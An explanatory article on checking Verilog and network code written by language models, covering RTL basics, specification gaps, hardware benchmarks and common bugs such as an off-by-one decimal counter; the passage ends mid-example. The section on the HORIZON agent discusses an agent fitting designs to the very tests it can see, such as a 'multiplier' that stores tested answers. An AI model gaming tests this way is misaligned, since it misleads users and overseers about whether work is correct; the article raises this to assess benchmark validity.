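# Checking hardware designs and network code written by language models without being an expert in either

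## What does it mean for a circuit or a network program to be correct?

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages that look much like programming languages, and they also write code for the software that moves data across the internet. Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce both on request. The result usually compiles and reads well, but it can still be wrong, and someone who has never designed a chip or implemented a network protocol will have trouble telling.

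A circuit or network program is correct if it meets its specification, which is a statement, in prose or in a formal language, of what the design must do. A circuit that adds two numbers flawlessly is therefore incorrect if it was supposed to subtract them.

### Registers, a clock and a few lines of Verilog

Most digital circuits consist of registers and combinational logic. A register stores bits. Combinational logic computes new bits from existing ones and stores nothing, so after a short delay its outputs depend only on its current inputs. A clock signal switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and at each tick every register loads a new value and holds it until the next tick. When a chip powers up, its registers hold unpredictable values, so a reset signal forces them into a known state.

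A register-transfer level (RTL) description defines a circuit as registers and the logic that computes their next values at each tick. Designers usually write RTL in Verilog or in SystemVerilog, the larger language that has absorbed it. The complete module below is meant to detect when the input `d` goes from 0 to 1 and to raise the output `rise` for one clock period.

```verilog
module edge_detect (
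  input  logic clk, rst, d,
  output logic rise
);
  logic cur, prev;

  assign rise = cur & ~prev;

  always_ff @(posedge clk)
    if (rst) begin
      cur  <= 0;
      prev <= 0;
    end else begin
      cur  <= d;
      prev <= cur;
    end
endmodule
```

The `assign` line is combinational logic that makes `rise` 1 exactly when `cur` is 1 and `prev` is 0. The `always_ff` block describes two registers. While `rst` is 1, each tick sets both to 0. Otherwise `cur` takes the value of `d`, and `prev` takes the value that `cur` had before the tick. If both hold 0 when `d` goes to 1 and stays there, the next tick sets `cur` to 1 and leaves `prev` at 0, so `rise` is 1. One tick later both hold 1, and `rise` returns to 0.

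The last two assignments describe two pieces of hardware that both exist all the time and change on the same tick, so `prev` receives the old value of `cur`. A programmer who reads them from top to bottom, as in ordinary software, will wrongly conclude that `prev` receives the new value. Baas makes the same point about whole circuits in course notes from the University of California, Davis. They all operate at once, which seems natural once one remembers that the code stands for transistors and wires.

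The parallel behaviour depends on the `<=` operator. Cummings (2000) explains in *Nonblocking Assignments in Verilog Synthesis, Coding Styles That Kill!* that the simulator first evaluates the right-hand sides, then updates the left-hand sides at the end of the time step. A plain `=` does both at once, before the next statement runs. If the module above used `=`, `cur` would take the value of `d`, and then `prev` would take the new value of `cur`. The code would still be legal Verilog, but the two registers would always be equal, so `rise` would always be 0.

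Cummings gives a similar case with a pipeline of three registers, which should delay a value by three ticks. If the assignments use `=` and are written in the obvious order, the pipeline becomes a single register. If each `=` assignment is in its own block, synthesis, the step that turns the text into gates, produces the right pipeline, but a simulator may run the blocks in any order and so may show the wrong behaviour. Cummings tries four ways of writing the pipeline with `=`. Three are sure to produce the right hardware, but only one is sure to simulate correctly. All four versions with `<=` are sure to do both. Cummings wrote this for working engineers, and remarks that even very experienced ones do not fully understand `<=`.

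### From the text to a chip

A design starts as a specification, and an engineer (or a model) writes RTL to match it. According to slides from Columbia University, engineers then simulate the design "to death", synthesise it and analyse its timing. A simulator computes what the circuit would do at each clock tick on inputs that somebody has chosen. Synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of elementary gates and registers and the connections between them. Timing analysis checks that signals settle before the next tick. Other tools then place the gates on the chip and route the wires, and a factory makes masks, the stencils it uses to print the chip layer by layer.

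A fault found before a chip's masks are made takes an engineer's time to fix. One found afterwards can require a respin, which means new masks and another round of manufacturing. In the 2025 article *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification at Siemens EDA, puts the cost of a mask set for a 3-nanometre chip at tens of millions of dollars and adds that one respin can wipe out an entire product cycle. Siemens EDA sells verification software and so has good reason to stress the danger, but no one disputes that the gates in a manufactured chip, unlike software, can't be replaced with a download. Software running on the chip can work around only some faults.

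A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a cheaper kind of chip whose logic the owner can reload, so an RTL fault there is closer to a software bug. A beginner with a generated design will most likely try it on an FPGA first.

### Protocols, parsers and router settings

A network protocol is an agreement about what messages look like and what each side does when one arrives or fails to arrive. For example, to open a connection in the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the web's traffic, a client sends a message with a "synchronise" flag and waits. The server replies with its own synchronise flag and an acknowledgement. The client then acknowledges the reply, and the connection is open.

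Each endpoint is always in some state, such as "listening", "waiting for an answer" or "established", and the correct response to a message can depend on that state. The states, together with the messages and timeouts that move an endpoint between them, make up the protocol state machine. Because networks lose packets, a sender starts a timer when it transmits data and sends the data again if no acknowledgement comes in time. Opening a connection is relatively easy when nothing fails, but a programmer must also decide what happens when one machine crashes and restarts while the other still treats the connection as open.

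A protocol implementation has to get its states, timers and replies right. A packet parser has the narrower job of turning raw bytes into named fields or rejecting them, but it can still be unsafe. For example, each TCP header contains its own length, and a parser that uses this number without checking it against the bytes that arrived may read past the end of the packet.

A router configuration is a list of settings for software that somebody else wrote, such as which neighbours to exchange routes with and which traffic to drop. Many routers apply a filter's rules in order and stop at the first match. If a rule that admits all web traffic comes before a rule that blocks web traffic from one address, the blocking rule never takes effect, even though the router loads both rules without an error.

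Network protocols have written specifications, mostly in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). The first RFC dates from April 1969, and the series includes general contributions as well as standards (Daigle, 2007, *The RFC Series and RFC Editor*). RFCs are published through five streams, and only the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) stream creates Internet Standards, according to the RFC Editor, which publishes the series. The RFC Editor advises readers to check a document's status, updates and reported errors before relying on it.

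That advice matters in practice because a published RFC never changes, with one exception. Later documents update or replace it instead (IETF, *About RFCs*). The classic TCP specification, RFC 793, dates from 1981, and changes to it accumulated "in a piecemeal fashion" (Eddy, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*) until Eddy's 2022 standard replaced it and six other RFCs. A program can therefore follow RFC 793 exactly and still implement an obsolete version of TCP.

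The specification for a router configuration is whatever the operator wants the network to do, and often nobody has written that down.

### Does it build, does it meet the specification, is the specification right?

"Is this code correct?" combines three questions: does the code build, does it meet its specification, and is the specification what the person wanted?

A compiler or synthesis tool can check on its own whether code builds, usually within minutes for a small design. Passing this check is little evidence that the code is correct. The edge detector with the wrong assignment sign passes, for example, even though the circuit it describes is useless.

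A tool can check whether code meets its specification only after somebody has written the specification in a form the tool can use. How conclusive the check is depends on the method. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes tests, which cover finitely many inputs, from proofs, which cover all of them. Even a plain adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 10^22 years, so tests can only sample them. A proof covers every input, but only for the property that somebody stated.

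A specification can also fail to cover a case. The edge detector's instruction was "when `d` goes from 0 to 1, hold `rise` at 1 for one clock period". Suppose `d` is already 1 during reset and stays there. Reset forces both registers to 0, so at the first tick afterwards `cur` becomes 1, `prev` stays 0, and `rise` goes to 1 even though `d` has not changed. The instruction does not cover this case. Whether it is a fault depends on what `d` is used for, which no tool can work out from the Verilog. If `d` comes from the start button of a saw and the button has jammed, the saw starts by itself. If `d` is a "data ready" line, the designer may want exactly this pulse.

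Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader will expect 1, 2, 3, 4, and another will expect 1, 3, 4, because 2 appeared twice. A model picks one of these readings, and the code looks equally good either way, so only the user can decide which is correct.

A formal statement of what the user wants can also be wrong. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification needed to require that the result contain an element *exactly when* both lists contain it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification still accepted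 them.

TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri worked on, helps users judge code. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they differ, and asks the user to approve or reject a concrete output. In a trial with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The trial was small, used ordinary programming exercises, and relied on users who could recognise the right answer. Someone who doesn't know what a TCP endpoint should do after the other side restarts can't usefully approve or reject an output.

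The 3DGen system, also in Lahiri's survey, uses language models to turn RFC prose into a formal description of a message format. Another tool then generates a network parser from that description, with a proof that the parser matches it. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. The proof does not show whether the formal description matches the RFC.

### Experts ship faults too

Experts have these problems too. The chip industry usually measures first-silicon success, which means the first version back from the factory can go into production without a respin (a revised design and another manufacturing run). In the 2026 survey by Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group, 5% of chip respondents reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024, and the overwhelming majority reported several spins (Siemens EDA, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 2026).

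The survey had 604 participants, 320 on chip projects and 284 on FPGA projects, so 5% of the chip group is about 16 people. These teams take verification seriously, spending roughly half of their project time on it, according to the summary in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

The 5% is only a rough figure. Siemens EDA warns against reading the results as separate causal claims, and notes that an especially large share of the participants work on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. Those are some of the hardest chips to build, so the rate for a simple controller could be quite different.

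The trend is even less reliable. Foster told the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering, in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, that the rate had historically been around 30% before it fell to 24% and then 14%. But the survey's method of recruiting participants changed in 2024, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* cautions against directly comparing results from before and after the change. Many participants also skipped certain questions in 2024.

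Even the comparison between 2024 and 2026 is uncertain, because the sources describe the sampling differently. The methodology paper describes both groups as coming from a commercial sample provider, whereas Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from industry lists. At least one account must be incomplete. The drop from 14.4% to 5% is too large for chance alone to explain, but a change in who answered could explain part of it.

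Some respins are planned. Semiconductor Engineering quotes Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of design tools, as saying that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. The sponsor also sells tools meant to prevent respins.

Despite all these doubts, a first attempt at a complex chip usually fails to reach production. Even at the old 30% success rate, seven projects in ten needed another try.

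These results include experts who use AI. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI in verification beyond the pilot stage, though only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. We can't tell from the survey how the same teams would have done without it.

Experts often trace respins to the specification. Schirrmeister, citing the 2024 survey, attributes 70% of respins to design errors from changes in the specification, and explains this as somebody having misunderstood it. Changing a specification is different from misunderstanding it, so the figure is rough. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes a related failure in which every block is correct and every formal property passes, yet the finished product fails because its parts interact in a way that no team's written requirements covered.

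## How reliable are language models at writing hardware?

The Siemens EDA survey describes teams in which people and AI tools work together. Researchers measure how well models do by themselves using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of design tasks with an automatic grader. The best scores published in 2026 range from 12% on one kind of hardware task to 100% on several others. Most of that spread comes from differences between the tests, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the test's tasks and grading method.

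### How a benchmark turns designs into a percentage

A typical task gives the model an English description of a module and the names of its inputs and outputs. The model writes Verilog, and the grader compiles it and simulates it alongside a reference design that the benchmark's makers trust. The attempt passes only if the outputs match on every test input.

Models are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a correct design once and a faulty one the next time. Benchmarks therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes. To estimate it, researchers generate n attempts, count the c attempts that pass, and compute

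pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The 92% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five designs works. For anyone else, pass@1 is the relevant figure.

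A pass@1 score of 50% can mean that the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task half the time. Retrying a failed task is useless in the first case but often works in the second.

### The older benchmarks are nearly used up

The two most widely used hardware benchmarks are VerilogEval, with 156 tasks, and RTLLM, with 50. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that their designs are short, averaging 16 lines of code for VerilogEval, about the length of the edge detector in the previous section, and 48 for RTLLM. In January 2025 the start-up ChipAgents (2025) announced that its agent, a program that lets a model use tools and revise its own work, had solved 152 of the 156 VerilogEval tasks.

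The more recent *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a description, a development environment and up to 60 turns to write, simulate and revise a design. Each agent also writes its own reference model, a program that predicts the correct outputs, and checks its design against it. The grader then compares the final design with a second reference model that the agent never sees. The grader first tries edge cases and random inputs, then uses a solver to look for inputs that reach parts of the design the earlier inputs missed.

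The table gives pass@1, in per cent, for five of the models that Wu and colleagues tested. The last column gives scores on their new benchmark, BEHAVE-Eval, which has 60 tasks from fields such as signal processing, cryptography and compression.

| Model | VerilogEval | RTLLM | CVDP (description to RTL) | BEHAVE-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.4 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96.8 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 88.3 |
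| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4 | 90.0 | 81.7 | 55.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.9 | 88.0 | 72.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.6 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 Terra failed only one task on VerilogEval and one on RTLLM, so these benchmarks have almost no room left to show improvement. The scores on the three older benchmarks may be slightly high because Wu and colleagues first repaired inconsistent task descriptions, and a model cannot reliably pass a task whose description contradicts its grader.

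A high score on an old benchmark is also a poor guide to performance on a new one, so a buyer can learn very little from a vendor's claim of 95% on VerilogEval. Qwen3.8-27B is slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on VerilogEval but 33 points behind it on BEHAVE-Eval. Claude Haiku 4.5 solves more than nine in ten VerilogEval tasks but little more than a third of the harder ones.

BEHAVE-Eval has only 60 tasks, though. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 51 (85.0%) and DeepSeek solved 53 (88.3%), so the order of the top two could easily be luck. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Terra's true success rate is about 74% to 92%.

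The third column comes from CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems), which Pinckney and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2025. It has 783 human-written problems in 13 categories, which include writing new designs, modifying existing code, fixing bugs and writing tests. At that time, no model solved more than 34% of the code-generation problems in a single attempt. The 95.7% in the table came little more than a year later, but it covers only one category, writing RTL from a description, and the agents had tools and 60 turns, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gets 72.2% under the new conditions, so the tools probably account for a good part of the rise.

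### What 100% means when the agent can see the grader

In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (June 2026), Yu, Deng and colleagues describe HORIZON, an agent that solved every task in VerilogEval, RTLLM and nine CVDP categories. It also solved all but one task in ChipBench, a newer benchmark. They attribute that failure to a mismatch between the task's description and its grader, so they count ChipBench as complete too.

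*ChipBench* was only five months old. A separate group, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), had built it because models were already scoring near the maximum on older benchmarks. It contains 44 realistic modules with complex hierarchies, meaning modules built out of other modules. Claude 4.5 Opus, then one of the strongest models, scored 30.74% on writing these modules, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Benchmark for AI-Aided Chip Design That Evaluates LLMs Across 3 Critical Tasks* (2026).

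HORIZON has a model, GPT-5.3, edit the design files and run the benchmark's evaluator in a loop. If the design passes, HORIZON saves it and ends the task. If it fails, the model reads the error messages and simulation logs and tries again, with no human involved. After the first iteration, 47.8% of all tasks had passed. This is not a pass@1 score, because an agent that knows it will get more iterations can leave work for later. VerilogEval and RTLLM reached 100% by the second iteration and ChipBench by the fifth. The CVDP tasks that involve completing partly written designs started at 3.2% and took 82 iterations to reach 100%. The whole campaign used about 210 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and CVDP accounted for 97% of them. Most of the tokens were text the model had already read and could reuse with little computation.

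The result is good evidence that a current model can repair its hardware code when told precisely what is wrong, but much weaker evidence that the finished designs are correct. In HORIZON, the agent reads the output of the same evaluator that decides whether it has succeeded, so it may fit the design to those particular tests. In an extreme case, a "multiplier" could contain a list of the tested number pairs and their products, pass every test, and multiply nothing else correctly. Yu and colleagues raise fitting to the tests as a risk, but do not report seeing their agent do it. They add that existing benchmarks for hardware agents generally cannot detect it.

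Repeated attempts can produce false passes even without such fitting. Suppose 1% of wrong designs happen to pass a task's tests. An agent that submits one wrong design will nearly always fail. If it submits 82, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^82, or about 56%. The 1% is invented and successive revisions aren't really independent, but a fixed set of tests does become less trustworthy each time an agent retries against it.

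Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks show the agent useful error messages while it works, but score it on separate hidden tests. BEHAVE already hides its final reference model in this way, so its 95.7% on one CVDP category is better evidence of correct designs than HORIZON's 100% on the same category. The comparison is imperfect because the two used different language models and Wu and colleagues altered some of the tasks.

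HORIZON started with an evaluator that specialists had written for each task. But a beginner who asks a model for a new circuit has no evaluator until somebody writes one. If the model writes it, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the design and the test.

### Much lower scores on harder tests

RTL-BenchLS, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 10,028 designs. It grades a model's design by equivalence checking, which either proves that the design gives the same outputs as the original for every input or finds an input on which they differ. No one has to write tests, because the original design serves as the standard.

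In the first task, the round trip, a model describes a design in prose no longer than the original code, then has to rebuild the design from that description alone. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on 23.1% of designs. It succeeded on 17.1% when the description could be only half as long, and on 52.1% when it could write the description as a Python program instead of prose.

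A round trip can fail when the model describes the circuit or when it rebuilds it, so these figures don't measure how often a model writes correct Verilog from a good description. One of the designs was a 16-bit checksum circuit that combines bits at positions 0, 5 and 12. GPT-4o wrote that "certain bits" changed, without giving the positions, so it could not rebuild the circuit. Two other models listed the positions and succeeded. The gap between prose and Python matters to anyone who requests a circuit in plain English, because the model lost much more information when it wrote prose, even though it was writing for itself.

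In the second task, the model must restore a hidden block of a design from the surrounding code and a short description that it wrote itself. All eight models scored between 21.9% and 28.2%. In one example, the hidden block computed the overflow flag of a circuit that both adds and subtracts. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the textbook formula, which is right when this circuit adds but wrong when it subtracts.

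Wang and colleagues also collected 108 real bug reports from public hardware projects, along with the fixes the maintainers accepted. Each model was given the report and the faulty code, and its repair had to be equivalent to the maintainers' fix. The best model, DeepSeek-v3.2, succeeded on 12.0% of the bugs. One fix required changing a single "+2" to "+1" in a processor's memory protection. GPT-4o changed every "+2" it found, which damaged unrelated parts of the design.

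All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest are from 2025, and GPT-4o is older, so 23% and 12% are not reliable estimates of the current limit.

Two newer evaluations do test recent agents, and their scores are also low. In October 2026 Nvidia and ChipAgents released a benchmark on which the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. ChipAgents describes the benchmark in a post by Gunukula, Wang and Zhang, which *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), another chip-design benchmark, cites as *Introducing Build-A-Chip-Bench: From workload specification to GDS*. GDS is the file format in which designers send a finished layout to the factory, so the task in the title is much larger than writing RTL. ChipAgents' chief executive says the score is low because the benchmark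 covers the complete design flow, which makes it harder than existing ones. The company sells design agents to chip makers, and its chief executive would not say whether Nvidia is an investor or a customer, according to *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) also tests the whole path from specification to physical layout. It has 24 digital tasks and 9 analogue tasks (for circuits that handle continuous voltages instead of bits). Six agents made 396 runs in total, and 25.0% of the digital submissions and 35.2% of the analogue ones qualified. The totals are consistent with each agent attempting every task twice, which would mean that 72 of 288 digital runs succeeded.

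To qualify, a digital design must behave correctly and pass physical checks, with timing and power analyzed after layout, so a submission with correct RTL can still fail. Wong reports that agents struggled with interactions between design stages, with repairing faults that the tools had already diagnosed, and with keeping a workable version once they had one. An agent could in principle avoid the last problem by saving its last valid design, as HORIZON does. The 25.0% is an average over six agents, so the best of them may have done considerably better.

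### Why the scores are so far apart

Design size is the best-documented cause, because Wang and colleagues ran the same models on several benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 80.1% of the original VerilogEval tasks. When it had to describe the VerilogEval designs in prose and rebuild them, it succeeded on 62.2%. That 18-point drop reflects the change of task and probably a change in how strictly the answers were graded. On the same describe-and-rebuild task with the RTL-BenchLS designs, it succeeded on 23.1%, a further drop of 39 points.

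Wang and colleagues also averaged the results of the prose round trip over all eight models, and found that success fell below 10% for designs of more than 200 lines. The downward trend is more believable than the exact figures, which seem inconsistent. The paper reports 40% to 55% success for designs of fewer than 100 lines but only about 14% over all lengths, even though the designs average 63 lines and so most of them should be short.

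A model is more likely to make a mistake in a larger design. If a chip needs 20 modules and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is only 54%. That figure doesn't count faults in how the modules work together. Size can't explain all the errors, though, since the models did badly at repairing bugs even in short designs.

Tools explain part of the remaining gap. The agents in BEHAVE and HORIZON could compile, simulate and correct their code many times, whereas the models in RTL-BenchLS answered without doing so. Compiling usually exposes a missing semicolon, and simulation may expose a wrong output. But the agents in IC-Atlas also had design tools and feedback, and three quarters of their digital submissions failed. Tools help most when the feedback is quick and identifies the fault. Yu and colleagues note that most of their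 own benchmark tasks gave such feedback, but that feedback on a design's speed, area or power can take days or weeks.

Strict grading lowers scores too, sometimes unfairly. Equivalence checking against an original catches faults that a simulation's tests miss, but it can also reject a design that a user would have accepted. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem for graders that compare outputs at every clock tick. If a specification requires one result per input but sets no delay, a design that takes two ticks and one that takes three both satisfy it, but a tick-by-tick comparison will fail one of them. BEHAVE therefore records which inputs the circuit accepted and which results came out, and compares their values without requiring the same delay. Part of the difference between 23% and 95% may come from a strict grader rejecting correct designs, although most of the errors that Wang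 and colleagues classified were real, such as wrong arithmetic and missing states.

The last explanation is that models may have seen the answers. VerilogEval's tasks come from HDLBits, a public website of Verilog exercises, and learners have posted their solutions online for years. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably read many of them, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Researchers call this overlap between test material and training data contamination. The benchmarks LiveVerilogEval and NotSoTiny address this problem. NotSoTiny takes its tasks from circuits that people submit to Tiny Tapeout, a programme that puts many small designs on one chip, and adds new designs as the programme releases them.

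It is hard to say how much contamination matters. Qwen3.8-27B scored 97.4% on VerilogEval but only 55.0% on BEHAVE-Eval. The drop could be because the model had memorised the older exercises or because the new tasks are larger. Wu and colleagues built the new tasks from public software, such as Python programs, rather than existing Verilog. The training data may therefore include the algorithm, but it is less likely to include a circuit the model could copy.

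RTL-BenchLS is evidence that memory alone does not decide the score. Its designs come from public code repositories and published collections of AI training data, so the models may well have seen many of them. In the round trip, the model also reads the complete design moments before it has to rebuild it from a prose description. The best model still failed this test on more than three quarters of the designs.

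## Why does wrong hardware code look right?

Language models are trained on far more software than hardware code, because programmers publish a lot of Python and C while chip companies publish few of their designs. Software runs one statement at a time, while the parts of a circuit, like the edge detector's two registers, all work at once. Verilog borrows much of its syntax from C, so a pattern carried over from software often produces a line that is legal Verilog but describes the wrong circuit. A reader who knows only software is used to the same patterns, so the line looks right to them.

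In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) blame both the sequential habits and the shortage of RTL. In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) add that writing one token at a time is poorly suited to parallel hardware. This point is less convincing, since engineers also type from top to bottom. Neither paper measures how much each cause contributes.

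### Nvidia's study of 17 models

Liu and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, gave 17 models the 156 tasks of VerilogEval, with ten attempts at each. The models had no compiler, no simulator and no chance to revise. Each of a model's 1,560 attempts either passed the benchmark's tests or fell into one of four error levels:

- A syntactic error means that the parser rejects the text, for example because an `end` is missing.
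- A semantic error means that the text parses but breaks a rule that a tool can check without running the design, such as connecting to a port that does not exist.
- A solvable functional error means that the design builds but fails the tests, and the same model passes on at least one other attempt at the task.
- An unsolvable functional error means that the design builds but fails the tests, and none of the model's ten attempts at the task passes.

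Nobody can tell the two functional levels apart by reading the code, because the difference depends on the model's other attempts. The table shows the percentage of attempts at each level for six of the models.

| Model | Pass | Syntactic | Semantic | Solvable functional | Unsolvable functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
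| GPT-5.2 | 76.9 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| CodeV-R1-Distill-7B | 66.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4 | 29.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9 | 57.4 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 19.7 |

A beginner can use a compiler to reject designs that don't build, so the dangerous errors are functional ones, where a design builds but behaves incorrectly. GPT-5.4 scores 17 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro only because Gemini makes so many syntax errors. Of the designs that build, 91% of Gemini's are correct, compared with 83% of GPT-5.4's.

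Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from one field, makes this problem worse in one respect. CodeV-R1-Distill-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fine-tuned on RTL. The fine-tuning cut syntactic and semantic errors from 63.9% of attempts to 5.2% and raised the pass rate from 11.9% to 66.3%, but functional failures rose from 24.1% to 28.5%. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model, where functional failures rose from 15.3% to 22.0%, and in two models they trained by rewarding designs that passed tests.

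They conclude that such training only teaches models to write code that compiles. The Qwen figures don't support this, because the share of compiling designs that were correct rose from 33% to 70%. The conclusion fits their own two models better, since that share fell from about 83% to 81%. Functional failures probably rose because many designs that used to fail to compile now reach the tests and fail there.

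For someone judging the output, the important change is that the build step exposed 73% of the Qwen model's failed attempts before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards.

### Are the unsolvable tasks really unsolvable?

The 17 models together solved 150 of the 156 tasks, but no single model solved more than 148, so each model failed at least two tasks that another solved. Some failures may also reflect the limit of ten attempts per task. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will still fail all ten about 35% of the time, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts could move some tasks into the solvable group. They also used a setting that keeps a model's answers similar, which makes a lucky success less likely.

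That leaves six tasks that no model solved. Liu and colleagues attribute them to complex reasoning about time or to unusual specifications. But one of the six just asks for eight D flip-flops, which are one-bit registers, triggered by the rising edge of the clock. The whole answer is one line:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) q <= d;
```

Models that can write a working state machine can surely write this, so the grader is more likely to be at fault. *EvolVE* (2026), a paper on searching for better Verilog, repaired VerilogEval with the help of chip engineers. It found that several of the benchmark's reference designs use an `initial` statement to give a register a starting value. The engineers removed these statements as unsuitable for synthesis. Without such a statement or a reset, a simulator gives the register the value `x`, meaning "unknown", until the first tick. If the reference starts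 at 0 and the model's design starts at `x`, the outputs differ and the design fails.

Another of the six tasks is to write a flip-flop with no reset whose next value is the exclusive-or (XOR) of an input and the flip-flop's current output. In simulation, that output starts as unknown (`x`), and XOR with an unknown value is unknown, so it stays `x` forever. A design that follows the description exactly can never match a reference that starts at 0.

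In a third task, the model must repair a multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs. Li and colleagues checked the benchmark and found that the task's tests don't match the behaviour its description specifies. *EvolVE* corrected the task.

Six tasks amount to 60 attempts per model, and Claude Opus 4.6's 4.2% rate of unsolvable errors is about 66 attempts, so those six tasks could account for nearly all of them. In a newer test by Li and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon solved 147 of the 152 VerilogEval tasks that their check had found sound, with one attempt at each and no tools. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) examines the six designs that its system failed on across VerilogEval and RTLLM. It attributes three failures to contradictions between the description and the tests, one to an ambiguous description, and only two to the model.

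The faulty tasks also make models look worse at handling time than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 100% of attempts on arithmetic tasks and 71.7% on what Liu and colleagues call sequential logic, mostly small circuits with registers. Four of the six never-solved tasks are among the 23 in that group, and without them Opus's pass rate there is about 87%. The remaining gap is consistent with models carrying over habits from software, but Opus also passed 95.6% of attempts on state machines, which have to keep track of time too. The evidence for this is stronger in weaker models. GPT-5.1, for example, passed 93.8% of attempts on arithmetic and 50.6% on state machines.

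### A decimal counter that reaches ten

As an example of a solvable functional error, Liu and colleagues show a four-bit counter that should count from 0 to 9 and then return to 0. The model wrote:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) cnt <= 0;
  else if (cnt >= 10) cnt <= 0;
  else cnt <= cnt + 1;
```

Starting from 0 with the reset off, the counter behaves like this:

| Ticks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
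|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two agree up to the ninth tick. At the tenth tick, the circuit compares the value `cnt` already holds, 9, with 10. The comparison is false, so the counter adds 1 and shows 10 for a full clock period. The comparison is not true until the eleventh tick, when the counter returns to 0, so the counter has eleven states instead of ten.

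The faulty line reads naturally because it matches the English sentence "when the count reaches 10, go back to 0". It also resembles a correct Python program:

```python
cnt = cnt + 1
if cnt >= 10:
    cnt = 0
```

Here the program adds first and then tests. The variable briefly holds 10, but the next statement replaces it before anything else can read it. In the circuit, the test and the addition both use the old value, so the correct condition is `cnt == 9`, which looks to a programmer as if it stops one too early.

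A stopwatch built on the faulty counter would take eleven seconds to count ten, but a test that ran the counter for only nine ticks would not reveal the fault.

### More faults that read naturally

The wrong assignment operator, which silenced the edge detector in the first section, is a common fault. *EstRTL* (2026) reports that models confuse `=` and `<=`, mix up the high and low bits of a signal, and misunderstand timing. The following lines, inside a clocked block, swap two registers at each tick:

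```verilog
a <= b;
b <= a;
```

With `=` in place of `<=`, both registers end up with the old value of `b` instead of swapping values. In most software languages, the correct version would be a common beginner's mistake, because a programmer would expect to need a temporary variable for the swap.

An unintended latch comes from saying too little. A latch is a storage element that, unlike a register, doesn't wait for a clock tick. The code below should select one of three inputs:

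```verilog
always @(*)
  case (sel)
    2'd0: out = a;
    2'd1: out = b;
    2'd2: out = c;
  endcase
```

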